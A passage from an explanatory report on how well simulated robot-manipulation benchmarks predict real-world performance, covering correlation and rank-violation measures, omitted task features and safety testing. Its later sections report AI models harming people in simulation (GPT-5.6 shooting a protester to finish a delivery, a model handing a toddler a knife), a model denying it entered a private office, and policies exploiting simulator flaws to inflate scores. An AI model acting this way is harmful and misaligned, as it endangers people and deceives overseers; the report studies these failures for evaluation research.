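None of the benchmarks' developers seems to have published a reply, though they could partly defend their work. LIBERO's developers designed it to study how policies learn tasks one after another, and the small policy's score doesn't show how well LIBERO serves that purpose. Mees and colleagues deliberately kept CALVIN's objects simple and wrote in 2021 that they would add more realistic ones if progress required it.

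Some of the remedies take little work. A benchmark's developers could train a policy without language before release and publish its score as a baseline. They could also check how much the objects' starting positions vary by reading the stored starting states, as Allada and colleagues did, which requires no training. Jiang and colleagues also want benchmarks to state how large a gain must be to count as progress, and to require results for every episode. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) shows that this is practical. It reports paired tests on identical episodes for three benchmarks, with all methods run on the same model of graphics card. It also reports that its method is statistically indistinguishable from a close rival.

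Small gains also take more episodes to detect. Suppose that only the new policy succeeds in 1.8% of episodes and only the old one succeeds in 1.2%, a gain of 0.6 points. By the Wald formula, this gain would need about 2,300 episodes to reach the 5% threshold, and more to make a significant result likely. That many episodes is practical in simulation, where Choi and colleagues ran 2,000 LIBERO episodes in 18 minutes. On real robots, researchers can save time with a test that lets them stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods.

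To prevent overfitting, Jiang and colleagues recommend much wider variation in objects and scenes. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) adds a different kind of variation to CALVIN's 1,000 chains by moving the target, shifting the camera or pushing the arm while the robot works. SimplerEnv's organisers could restrict the training data or ask each team to report how close its data is to the test.

Jiang and colleagues think that, until benchmarks improve, the existing ones are useful for finding faults and comparing versions of one's own policy. They suggest that researchers who distrust a benchmark should be free to report results on a stronger one. RoboTwin is an obvious candidate because the small policy trails the best result there by more than 35 points, but a team that switches to it has to deal with its faulty success checks and 10-gram objects.

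## Whether simulated scores predict real-world performance

To measure predictive validity, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on a real robot, then compare the results. These results can agree in three ways. The success rates may match, so that a policy that succeeds 70% of the time in simulation also succeeds about 70% of the time on the robot. The policies may rank in the same order, even if their success rates differ between the two settings. Or a perturbation may have the same effect in both, so that a new camera angle that lowers a policy's success rate by 20 percentage points in simulation lowers it by about 20 on the robot.

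If three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 20% of real episodes but only 40%, 30% and 10% of simulated ones, a developer can still use the simulator to pick the best policy, because the ranking is the same. But a buyer who relies on the simulated rates will expect each policy to succeed half as often as it really does.

### Correlation and rank violations

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ is its simulated rate, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies, then

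r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The correlation between simulated and real rates is 1 if the plotted points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and about 0 if the simulated rates don't help predict the real ones. A simulator that halves every rate therefore has a correlation of 1.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, the paper that introduced SimplerEnv, added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest real gap to any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks against it, then averages these gaps:

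MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢⱼ is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. Suppose the real rates are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and the simulated rates are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. The simulator swaps the top two policies, whose real rates differ by 0.2, and places the last one correctly. The MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.133, and the correlation is 0.79.

An ordinary rank correlation penalises a simulator as much for swapping two policies of similar quality as for swapping an excellent policy with a mediocre one. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) instead penalises a swap according to the gap between the two policies' real-world performance. It cannot exceed the real gap between the best and worst policies, so any simulator scores well on it if all the policies are about equally bad.

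### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran an early test of this kind with a wheeled robot that had to stop within 20 cm of a given point. They put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned three arrangements, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a navigation simulator. Nine trained agents then made the same trips in the room and in the simulated copy. The 405 real trips took about 40 hours.

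With settings close to those of a 2019 competition, nearly every agent almost always succeeded in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. The correlation was higher for path efficiency, a score that gives successful trips more credit the closer they are to the shortest route, but the simulated scores still put nine of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

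Much of the mismatch between simulated and real scores came from how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that hit a wall in Habitat slid along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas the real robot stopped whenever its bumper touched something. During reinforcement learning, the agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through the wall, so an agent could appear to beat the shortest possible route.

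Kadian and colleagues then tested the simulator with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Correlations were highest with sliding off and no random error. The last row below is calculated from the agents' published averages.

| | Original settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
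| Pairs of agents in the wrong order | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Average gap between real and simulated efficiency | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The improved figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the settings that best fitted these nine agents and then reported the fit for the same nine. But there is a good physical reason to turn sliding off, and later navigation research, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), adopted the change. Adding a realistic feature doesn't guarantee a better forecast, however. Real motors make random errors, yet simulating them made the forecasts worse, perhaps because the error model did not match the conditions in that room.

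### How SimplerEnv matches a real robot

SimplerEnv applies the same idea to robot arms. It takes policies trained on recordings of real robots and tests them in simulated copies of the scenes where laboratories usually test them. Li, Hsu and colleagues concentrated on reproducing the robot's movements and camera images rather than copying everything exactly.

They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and compared the simulated hand's path with the real one's. They then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to reduce the average error in position and rotation. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed a Coke can when given the same commands the real arm had used to pick one up. Cruder joint settings raised the MMRV on this task from 0.031 to as much as 0.100.

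To make the simulated images match real ones, the researchers placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot and objects, copied real textures onto the objects, and adjusted the colour of the robot arm. Matching only some of these elements could make the simulated scores less reliable. In a drawer test, matching the background and drawer but not the arm gave an MMRV of 0.142 (lower is better), compared with 0.087 with no matching and 0.050 with all three matched. The researchers suspect that a mismatched scene disrupts a policy more than a uniformly artificial one.

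The table compares this method with two others for six policies on a Google robot. "Varied appearance" averages results over many random backgrounds, textures and lights. "Error on recordings" measures how much a policy's actions differ from those in demonstrations kept out of training, and involves no simulation.

| Method | r, pick up can | r, move object near another | r, drawer | Average r | Average MMRV |
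|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched appearance | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.056 |
| Varied appearance | 0.960 | 0.887 | 0.486 | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Error on recordings | 0.464 | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.375 |

A correlation of 0.924 is impressive, but the choice of policies helped. Three of the six were versions of RT-1 saved at different stages of training, one of them very early. Almost any simulator could rank that version below the finished one. Comparing two good policies with scores a few points apart would have been a harder test.

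SimplerEnv also predicted the effects of perturbations well. New plain table colours lowered the success of two RT-1 policies by an average of 4 points in reality and 2 in simulation, while patterned tables lowered it by 25 and 24. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the look of the robot's arm. The researchers tested this by wrapping the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than that of RT-1-X, another policy trained on the same data. This is stronger evidence than a correlation computed afterwards, because the weakness appeared in simulation before anyone looked for it on the robot.

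The exact physics mattered less. Plausible changes to the can's mass and the fingers' friction moved success rates by up to 15%, but the simulation still predicted real-world performance well. In RoboTwin, however, correcting the masses changed the policies' ranking. These results are compatible because RoboTwin's mass errors were far larger and the policies compared there had much closer scores.

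### A policy that failed only in simulation

*AutoEval* (2025) tested SimplerEnv with six policies, several of them newer, on a WidowX arm. The simulated scores sometimes matched the real ones well, as they did for opening a drawer. But when the task was to put a toy aubergine in a sink, Open-π0 succeeded in none of 50 simulated episodes and 47 of 50 real ones.

Remaining differences between the simulated and real scenes can affect one policy much more than another, and nobody can predict which one. A correlation measured on one group of policies is therefore only weak evidence about a new kind of policy. This matters because general vision-language models now compete with trained policies, and none of the comparisons between simulation and reality described here includes a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which controls a robot very differently from RT-1 or Octo.

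*AutoEval* proposes automating real trials instead of simulating them. A trained model judges whether each attempt succeeded, and another policy puts the objects back. One station ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours and needed human help three times. Its results had a 0.942 correlation with those of human-run trials. But real trials also have errors. After about eight hours of continuous use, the arm's motors overheated and the measured success rate of an unchanged policy began to drop.

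### REALM and POLARIS

SimplerEnv's pasted photographs work only with a fixed camera, but many current policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Two later projects render the whole scene in three dimensions, so they can test these policies. Both use the DROID set-up, a Franka robot arm with a standard arrangement of cameras.

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov et al., 2025) compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes. It tested three VLAs on seven tasks under five perturbations, in a laboratory scene that the VLAs had not seen in training and a simulated scene built to resemble it. It scored progress through a task's stages, such as reaching, grasping and lifting, instead of complete success. Real and simulated progress were strongly correlated, both overall and under each perturbation, and the two were close in value. REALM therefore offers some evidence for all three kinds of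 agreement.

Sedlacek and colleagues also report that every correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.001). This rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the simulator can separate similar policies. The study compared only three policies, and one of them, GR00T N1.5, made much less progress than the other two in the full benchmark. Part of the correlation may also come from the tasks, since a task that is easy on the real robot is likely to be easy in simulation. The paired trials covered only visual changes and changes that require different movements, so they don't show whether simulation matches reality for the rest of the full benchmark's 15 perturbations, several of which reword the instruction.

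In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues built simulated scenes from short videos of real ones. Software turns each video into a cloud of small coloured discs, which can be drawn from any angle, and a solid surface for the physics engine. They compared five vision-language-action models on six rigid-object tasks, with 20 real episodes per model and task. The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.83.

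To get this result, they first had to train every policy briefly on simulated images, using about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes that shared no objects with the test scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably. REALM needed no such training, and Sedlacek and colleagues argue that their images were realistic enough without it. The two projects used different rendering methods, but POLARIS also had a harder problem because it compared more policies, including an early and a finished version of π0. A drawback of the extra training is that it slightly alters the policy, so the method predicts the original policy's performance on a real robot from the altered copy's performance in simulation.

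Jain and colleagues ran the same policies on LIBERO after training them on its demonstrations. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to very good. The researchers also tried a learned video model, which generates the camera images that should follow from a robot's actions. It often generated false events when the robot touched an object, and its MMRV was 0.23.

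POLARIS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with results from RoboArena, in which a network of laboratories compares policies on real robots without the evaluators knowing which policy is which. But only four policies had scores in both, so by the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.33 to almost 1. The POLARIS tasks also covered only a small part of RoboArena's, so the agreement is encouraging but far from conclusive.

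Simulated success rates can still be wrong despite these correlations. Jain and colleagues say that their simulator is much better at ranking policies than at reproducing each policy's absolute performance. One policy, PaliGemma, did far worse in simulation than its real-world results would suggest.

### RoboDojo's two leaderboards

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones that do not duplicate them, and developers train each policy separately for simulation and for the real robots. The real tasks use three kinds of two-armed robot, with ten trials per task. Three evaluators score every real trial without knowing which policy produced it. Chen and colleagues had tested ten policies both in simulation and on real robots by July 2026. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

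| Policy | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.41 | 22.9 |
| X-VLA | 10.13 | 7.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.93 | 7.9 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.40 | 4.1 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.82 | 9.0 |
| π0 | 3.48 | 5.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.85 | 5.9 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.48 | 12.0 |
| DM0 | 0.45 | 0.0 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.23 | 1.6 |

Chen and colleagues describe the simulation and real-world rankings as only partially aligned. The correlation between the simulation and real-world averages is about 0.70, but it falls to about 0.47 without π0.5, which leads both rankings. InternVLA-A1 ranks eighth in simulation but second in the real world, and StarVLA-α ranks fourth in simulation but eighth in the real world.

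Of the 45 pairs of policies, 14 change order between simulation and the real world. Yet with scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the MMRV is only 0.045, lower than SimplerEnv's 0.056. It is low because nearly all the real scores are low, so the policies in most misranked pairs differ by only a few points in the real world. A small MMRV therefore may not indicate a good simulator when the real scores span a narrow range.

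The simulated and real rankings could disagree even if RoboDojo's physics is accurate, because the two sets of tasks differ. More than half of InternVLA-A1's real score comes from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles. Errors in RoboDojo's success checkers also affect the simulated scores. People controlling the robots succeeded in every real trial but in only 76% of simulated ones, which suggests that the simulated tasks, or the headset controls, are harder in ways that don't carry over to the real trials.

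RoboDojo shows how far a general score on one set of manipulation tasks predicts a general score on another. This may be the more relevant question for a buyer, since nobody will build an exact copy of the buyer's kitchen. In the real trials, DM0 often moved so erratically that the evaluators had to watch it closely or intervene. A simulated score hardly reflects this problem, because erratic movements in simulation only lower the score, while a real arm can break something or hurt someone.

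### A copy of a real apartment

The BEHAVIOR-1K team had a smaller but more detailed comparison in their 2024 paper. They scanned a mock apartment, built a simulated version, and had a two-armed mobile robot collect bottles and cups and put them in a bin. The robot again chose among ready-made actions. The researchers ran it in three ways:

| Setting | Who chose the actions | Runs | Success (%) |
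|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apartment | Trained policy | 50 | about 40 |
| Real apartment | Person | 27 | about 22 |
| Real apartment | Trained policy | 26 | 0 |

The run in which a person chose the actions helps show where the gap comes from. The person's choices were treated as optimal, so most of the failures had to come from carrying out the actions or detecting the objects. Grasping, which the simulator had assisted, was a major cause. Small driving errors were another. The simulated robot always knew exactly where it was, but the real one could stop in slightly the wrong place and then sometimes couldn't reach the next object.

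The trained policy had these problems too, and wrong choices accounted for 44% of its failures. The simulated and real images look almost identical to a person, but the real camera captured bright and dark areas less well, and the wood of the tables had a different texture. With one policy and one activity, the study cannot establish whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, but it does show that a policy can succeed 40% of the time in a careful simulated copy and almost never in the real setting.

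### How much of this covers cloth and liquids

Very little of the evidence comparing simulated and real scores covers non-rigid objects. Li, Hsu and colleagues chose rigid objects for SimplerEnv because physics engines simulate them best, and the paired tests in REALM and POLARIS also use tasks such as picking, stacking and opening drawers. *AutoEval* includes folding a cloth on the real robot, but SimplerEnv's simulator could not handle soft objects at the time, so there was no simulated score to compare. The BEHAVIOR-1K team trained policies in simulation to wipe a table with a wet cloth, but tested rubbish collection in the real apartment instead.

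FabricBench has matched real and simulated cloth tasks, but its real trials used only one policy. They show that the simulator roughly predicts which tasks are hard, but they can't show whether it predicts which policy is better. RoboDojo can simulate soft objects, and one of its real tasks is packing a backpack, but its real and simulated tasks aren't matched.

Artificial Analysis ran a test with physical robot arms in October 2026, a month before its simulated humanoid test, which includes pouring and laundry. Comparing a model's results on the two tests would not show whether simulated scores predict real-world performance, because the tests also use different robots.

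None of these studies compares several policies on the same pouring or folding task in both simulation and the real world, so the correlations found for rigid objects may not carry over. SimplerEnv's predictions held up despite moderate errors in mass and friction, but errors in cloth simulation can be much larger, as when simulated fingers pass through a shirt or fail to release it.

### When developers train for the simulated test

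Once a simulated benchmark becomes important, developers start to train for it, and they may find ways to raise the simulated score without improving the real robot's performance. The benchmark would then lose the correlation with real-world performance that made it attractive.

Adding a single policy can sharply reduce the measured agreement between simulated and real scores, even when the simulator stays the same. In a hypothetical example, four policies have real success rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the simulator reproduces them exactly. A developer then trains a fifth policy on demonstrations recorded in the simulator, close to the test positions. It scores 0.95 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot. Including it lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.16 and raises the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) from 0 to 0.46.

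Jiang and colleagues have already shown that the simulated half of this example is possible, using small policies they trained alongside the SimplerEnv test. SimplerEnv's published correlation doesn't cover such policies, because every policy used to calculate it had learned from real recordings. The POLARIS results are a milder warning, since a few hundred to a thousand steps of training on simulated scenes improved its forecasts but longer training made them worse.

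The sliding robots are the best-known case. In the original simulator, average path efficiency was 0.16 higher than in reality for the three agents trained with sliding allowed and 0.08 higher for the six trained without it. On the real robot, however, the three averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for the other six. Sliding had inflated their simulated scores without ruining their ability to navigate. Three agents are too few to be conclusive, and unlike the others, they trained without random movement errors.

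This suggests that training for a simulated test does harm only where the simulator rewards behaviour that doesn't work in the real world. Under the corrected settings, the agent with the highest simulated efficiency also performed best on the real robot. LeHome's simulated demonstrations likewise raised success on real household tasks. If organisers find and remove the simulator's exploitable errors, developers who try to raise their simulated scores will mostly be improving their robots.

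Organisers can also make such exploits harder. POLARIS gives every policy the same short training on scenes unrelated to the test. A new POLARIS test scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work, so organisers could replace the scenes before developers have adapted to them. RoboDojo checks each official entry on hidden layouts. Both measures work against memorised positions, but neither would have exposed the sliding robots, because Habitat applied the same rule in every scene.

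Only real trials can expose an exploit of that kind, and they need not take long. RoboDojo's 180 real trials of π0.5 took about three and a half hours, and its rules require verified entries to have results on all three real robots. The reply is therefore convincing for a benchmark whose organisers regularly repeat the comparison with hardware, but much less so for one that relies on a correlation published years ago. It would help to know how fast such a correlation weakens, which RoboDojo could measure by retesting the leading policies in simulation and on hardware each year. It would also need some matched pairs of simulated and real tasks, so that a change in the correlation would not simply reflect a difference between the tasks.

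## What the tasks leave out

Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks represent the domain that people draw conclusions about. Cronbach and Meehl say the developer establishes it by defining the domain and then sampling tasks from it systematically. This works well for arithmetic, because people largely agree on what it includes, but housework has no agreed list of tasks. A benchmark can also include the right tasks but leave out events that often occur during them, such as a child running through the kitchen while someone is carrying hot soup.

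Even when a simulator's scores match those of real robots, the match covers only the tasks that developers chose to include, so it does not show how agents would perform on the tasks left out.

### Chores people want done and skills children learn

Li and colleagues chose most of the activities in BEHAVIOR-1K by asking people in the United States what they wanted robots to do. They collected 2,090 activities from WikiHow articles and time-use surveys, then recruited 1,461 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to rate the activities on a 10-point scale. Each activity received 50 ratings.

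Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest. The benchmark consists of the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from the earlier version of BEHAVIOR. The list includes around 200 cleaning and more than 200 cooking activities.

This method favours unpleasant chores that many people share. It is a better basis for choosing a household robot's tasks than researchers' guesses, but an average can hide a strong need. Suppose five of the 50 raters give help with getting dressed a 10, while the other 45 give it a 3. The activity averages only 3.7, although it may matter more to those five people than having a bathroom floor cleaned. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge also uses just 100 of the 1,000 activities, so its scores reflect the survey only as well as those 100 do.

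Other developers choose tasks for the abilities they test. Artificial Analysis, for instance, includes chess in its humanoid benchmark, though games are among the things people least want to hand over to a robot. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on what children learn to do from birth to age six. It argues that general intelligence shows in tasks that combine several abilities, such as recognising objects, moving around and reasoning. It tests 17 general models on eight such tasks in a simulated home. Average scores ranged from 2.81 out of 100 for Llama-3.2 to 24.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

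| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of 17 models | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 48.0 | 36.7 | 54.0 |
| Selecting gifts | 68.1 | 54.0 | 69.1 |
| Building blocks | 10.0 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 5.1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Understanding buttons | 3.3 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Setting tables | 26.7 | 17.5 | 28.7 |
| Tidying up rooms | 22.8 | 9.5 | 23.2 |
| Preparing baggage | 12.4 | 5.3 | 12.4 |

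All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The models were far better at selecting gifts than at building with blocks, though most children learn to build with blocks first. The order in which children learn skills therefore doesn't show how hard those skills are for machines. The jigsaw puzzle hardly separated strong models from weak ones, since Qwen-VL-plus, second from last overall, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at it.

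Basing tasks on child development favours broad, basic abilities over useful ones. The study also leaves out much of what a small child has to learn, because the models call ready-made commands such as "PickUp" instead of controlling a hand. Its "social activity" tasks are setting tables, tidying rooms and packing. Setting a table for three requires some knowledge of customs, but not the ability to work around other people.

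Developers can also look for gaps in existing benchmarks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, adapted 745 tasks from earlier benchmarks, 618 of them for robots with one arm, two arms or an arm on a mobile base. They added 411 new tasks, many of which involve moving objects, opponents, humanoids or dexterous hands. Their main results cover 456 hard tasks, chosen partly by removing tasks that a weaker model had solved. GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of these when it had to rely on the robot's sensors. That figure is useful for tracking progress, but it does not measure how often Astra would fail at ordinary requests.

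### Touch, sensor noise and worn parts

Supermarket robots have trouble with soft packaging. An employee of the retailer Bailian attributes this to the poor force feedback in many humanoids' grippers, which means things easily go wrong when they pick up a carton or a drinks bottle. The explanation appears in 李 and 王 (2026), *具身智能机器人沪上接受“大考”*, a Chinese news report on a contest for real robots in Shanghai.

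A simulator with rigid objects hides this problem. A harder squeeze always makes the grip more secure under the friction condition for holding a cube, and a rigid carton never bursts, so a policy could score well by gripping everything as hard as possible. Some platforms do supply information about force. UniVTAC, one of the benchmarks on which Zhou, Hou and colleagues tested Astra, has touch sensors, and agents in Embodied First Exam can read the torques in the robot's joints. But a robot will not learn to be gentle from such readings unless squeezing too hard can ruin the carton.

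Simulators can also give agents information that a real robot has to work out from its cameras. In the daily composite tasks, each model received a list of objects with their names, colours and positions. Wang and colleagues tested Astra on 391 tasks with and without this kind of privileged access. It succeeded in 77% of them when it had full access to the simulator's state and unlimited restarts, but in only 30% when it had to use sensors and, on most tasks, could not restart. Restarts helped it more than exact object positions did, so perfect sensing explains only part of the difference.

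Simulated robots usually start every episode in new condition. On a real robot, the rubber on the fingers wears smooth, and a grip that used to hold a cup may let it slip. The motors in *AutoEval* became less reliable within a single day. RoboEngineer, part of Embodied First Exam, comes close to testing for this by requiring agents to adapt a controller to physical properties they haven't been told. The Shanghai contest went further and introduced random equipment faults on real machines.

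李 and 王 also quote an industry report that one robot's success rates in simulated and real homes differed by up to 77 percentage points. Without details of the robot and its tasks, it is impossible to tell how much of that gap comes from sensors or wear.

### Other people and unclear requests

Most of the tasks described so far take place in an empty house, where a robot carrying a pot of soup can take the shortest route because there is no one to avoid. VRGym and TongSIM are exceptions, since both can put people in the scene. *HODAgent* (2026) adds a simulated user with a set personality, who talks to the robot and may interrupt it during a task. A program checks whether the robot completed the task, and a separate judge assesses how appropriately and truthfully it dealt with the user. An episode counts as a joint success only if it passes both. This tests how the robot handles conversation,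 but not how it responds to someone physically in its way, such as a toddler in a doorway.

A person told to "put the cup away" when there are two cups on the table would ask which one. On a benchmark where nobody can answer, a robot that guesses succeeds half the time, while one that stops to ask always fails. Developers who train for the score will train robots to guess. A platform can remove this incentive by including a simulated user who answers questions.

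An instruction can also assume something false, as when someone asks for the red cup and there is only a blue one. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests how vision-language-action models respond to such conflicts. The right response is to report the problem and leave the blue cup where it is, but an ordinary success checker cannot reward that.

### A world that waits

LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0 pause the simulated world while a policy computes its next action. *RAVEL* (2026) gives a good reason for the pause: it lets researchers compare manipulation skill without the effects of computing speed. A slow policy just takes longer if nothing in the scene moves by itself, but a delay can cause failure when objects are moving.

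Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, put moving targets into LIBERO scenes and added controlled delays. When the target moved at 10 cm per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds lowered success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, and on another from 86.5% to 74.0%. The average age of the image behind an action explains part of this. If a policy carries out H actions per image and computing takes as long as L actions, the average age, measured in actions, is

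(H − 1)/2 + L

Suppose H = 5 and each action lasts 50 milliseconds. Without a delay, the average age is two actions, or 100 milliseconds, and the target moves 1 cm in that time. A delay of 100 milliseconds makes L = 2 and raises the average age to 200 milliseconds, in which the target moves 2 cm. The robot may then miss a narrow plate by 1 cm more, though it might still hit a wide basket. Pauses also disrupt tasks that need continuous motion, such as pulling open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

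A robot can avoid the pauses by computing its next actions while it carries out the current ones. If it starts a new computation as soon as the previous one ends, the average age becomes (3L − 1)/2, or 125 milliseconds in the example. This recovers some of the lost success but takes more computing. *Reflex* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures a policy's real delay and adds the equivalent delay to the simulation.

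General models are much slower. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra spent about 90% of each run on a real Unitree G1 humanoid deliberating, so a minute of movement would take about ten minutes. A simulator that pauses while the model deliberates can make such a system look fast. In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026), GPT-Policy completed a task in 57.7 seconds of simulated time and ARP-Agent completed the same task in 101.9, but GPT-Policy's clock stopped during calls to the model, while ARP-Agent's kept running after the start.

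Embodied First Exam shows what happens when the world doesn't wait. In its Standard setting, the simulation pauses while the agent reasons. In its Realtime setting, the simulation keeps running, at a reduced speed for tasks that take a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues ran both versions of 54 tasks, nearly all of them tasks in which timing is essential, with one attempt per agent:

| Agent | Solved with pauses | Solved without pauses |
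|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 |

Without pauses, the three agents' combined successes fell from 48 to 26. Astra's lead over Gemini grew from 8 tasks to 12, so pausing had understated the difference between them. The agents also switched from mostly controlling the robot directly to mostly writing programs to control it. A score from a paused world may therefore measure a method that the agent would not use in a real kitchen.

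Whether a robot passes can also depend on when the result is checked. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives the example of an egg that is ready and then burns. If the test ends when the robot reports that it has finished, a robot that leaves the stove on can pass. The proposed remedy is to keep the simulation running for a while afterward and check conditions throughout.

### Success and harm

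Without a measure such as BEHAVIOR's disarrangement, a robot that puts a cup on a shelf but knocks a pan of hot oil off the stove on the way can still get full credit.

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) reports an extreme case in which general models controlled a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. A checker that looked only for the package would not have counted the shootings against GPT-5.6.

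Sometimes completing the task causes harm. 央视新闻's *聚焦应用安全 具身智能评测体系发布* (2026), a Chinese television news report, describes a safety test that asks a robot to lay a lamp's power cable across a lit candle. One robot did nothing, while another followed the instruction precisely and scored zero.

A rising success rate can be a sign of rising danger, because skill learned on safe tasks can carry over to dangerous ones. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers trained the policy π0 only on safe tasks and then gave it matching hazardous instructions on a real arm. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. When the training also included refusals, it completed 47.4% and 0.4%. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) found that vision-language-action models caused little harm in household scenes only because they could rarely do the tasks, and that further training on the tasks increased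 the harm.

*SafeStage* (2026) scores safety separately from success. Every task has at least one safe solution, so an unsafe result reflects the robot's actions rather than a task that couldn't be done safely. In 240 recorded episodes, its automatic evaluators caught 98.8% of the violations that human reviewers identified.

Rare accidents are harder to measure. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes a day. Even if a robot causes no harm in 500 benchmark episodes, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate of harm is about 3/500, or 0.6%. At that rate, a robot that did 20 tasks a day would cause harm about every eight days.

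### The same situations in words and in a simulator

General models often give safe answers when someone describes a dangerous situation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, tested whether this carries over to controlling a robot. The study gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, both as text questions and as tasks in which they controlled a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but did much worse with the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

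Bhamidipaty and colleagues caution that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the figures are not estimates of how often these failures would happen in real homes. The difference from the text results is more informative because the situations were the same. That difference may still be larger than it would be in randomly chosen scenarios, if these situations are easy for a robot to misread.

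The two failures probably have different causes. The researchers report that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, and a model that hasn't recognised the toddler or the knife may bring the knife without being willing to cause harm. A text question can't reveal this weakness because it already names the child and the knife. Poor perception might also explain why Fable entered the office, but it doesn't explain why a model that knew it had been inside would deny it. In the runs where Fable only suspected it had been inside, it may have been overconfident rather than deliberately lying. Better cameras or vision could help models recognise the toddler and the knife, but would do little to prevent the denials.

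Other studies found both kinds of failure. In *Look Before You Jump In*, 10 of the 12 general models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when they controlled the robot. Harm was most common when only the image showed the hazard, such as a cat in the path of a microwave door. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim. This suggests poor perception, though a model may notice something without mentioning it.

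In *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), the rate of hazardous actions across six models rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, mostly because of models with openly available weights. The models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. When controlling a robot, they also gave way to user pushback about twice as often as in chat. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) extends the comparison to a real two-armed robot and also concludes that models that refuse in text do not reliably refuse when controlling a robot.

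### When an omission matters

No test covers everything, and developers of virtual platforms can fairly say so in defense of their tasks, as long as they can limit their claims to what the tasks cover. People accept a driving test taken in July even though it doesn't include ice. Passing it shows that someone can drive in good conditions, which is still worth knowing.

Pausing the world while the model computes does little to weaken a test of stacking bowls. The bowls would stay where they are anyway, so the result still supports the claim that the robot can stack them, though perhaps very slowly. In a test of frying an egg, the same pause undermines the claim, because a real egg would have kept cooking and the robot might have succeeded only because the simulated one didn't. An omission is serious if the agent's success may have depended on it, or if the real job always includes the missing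 element. For example, a test without people can support a claim about a warehouse at night, but not one about a care home during the day.

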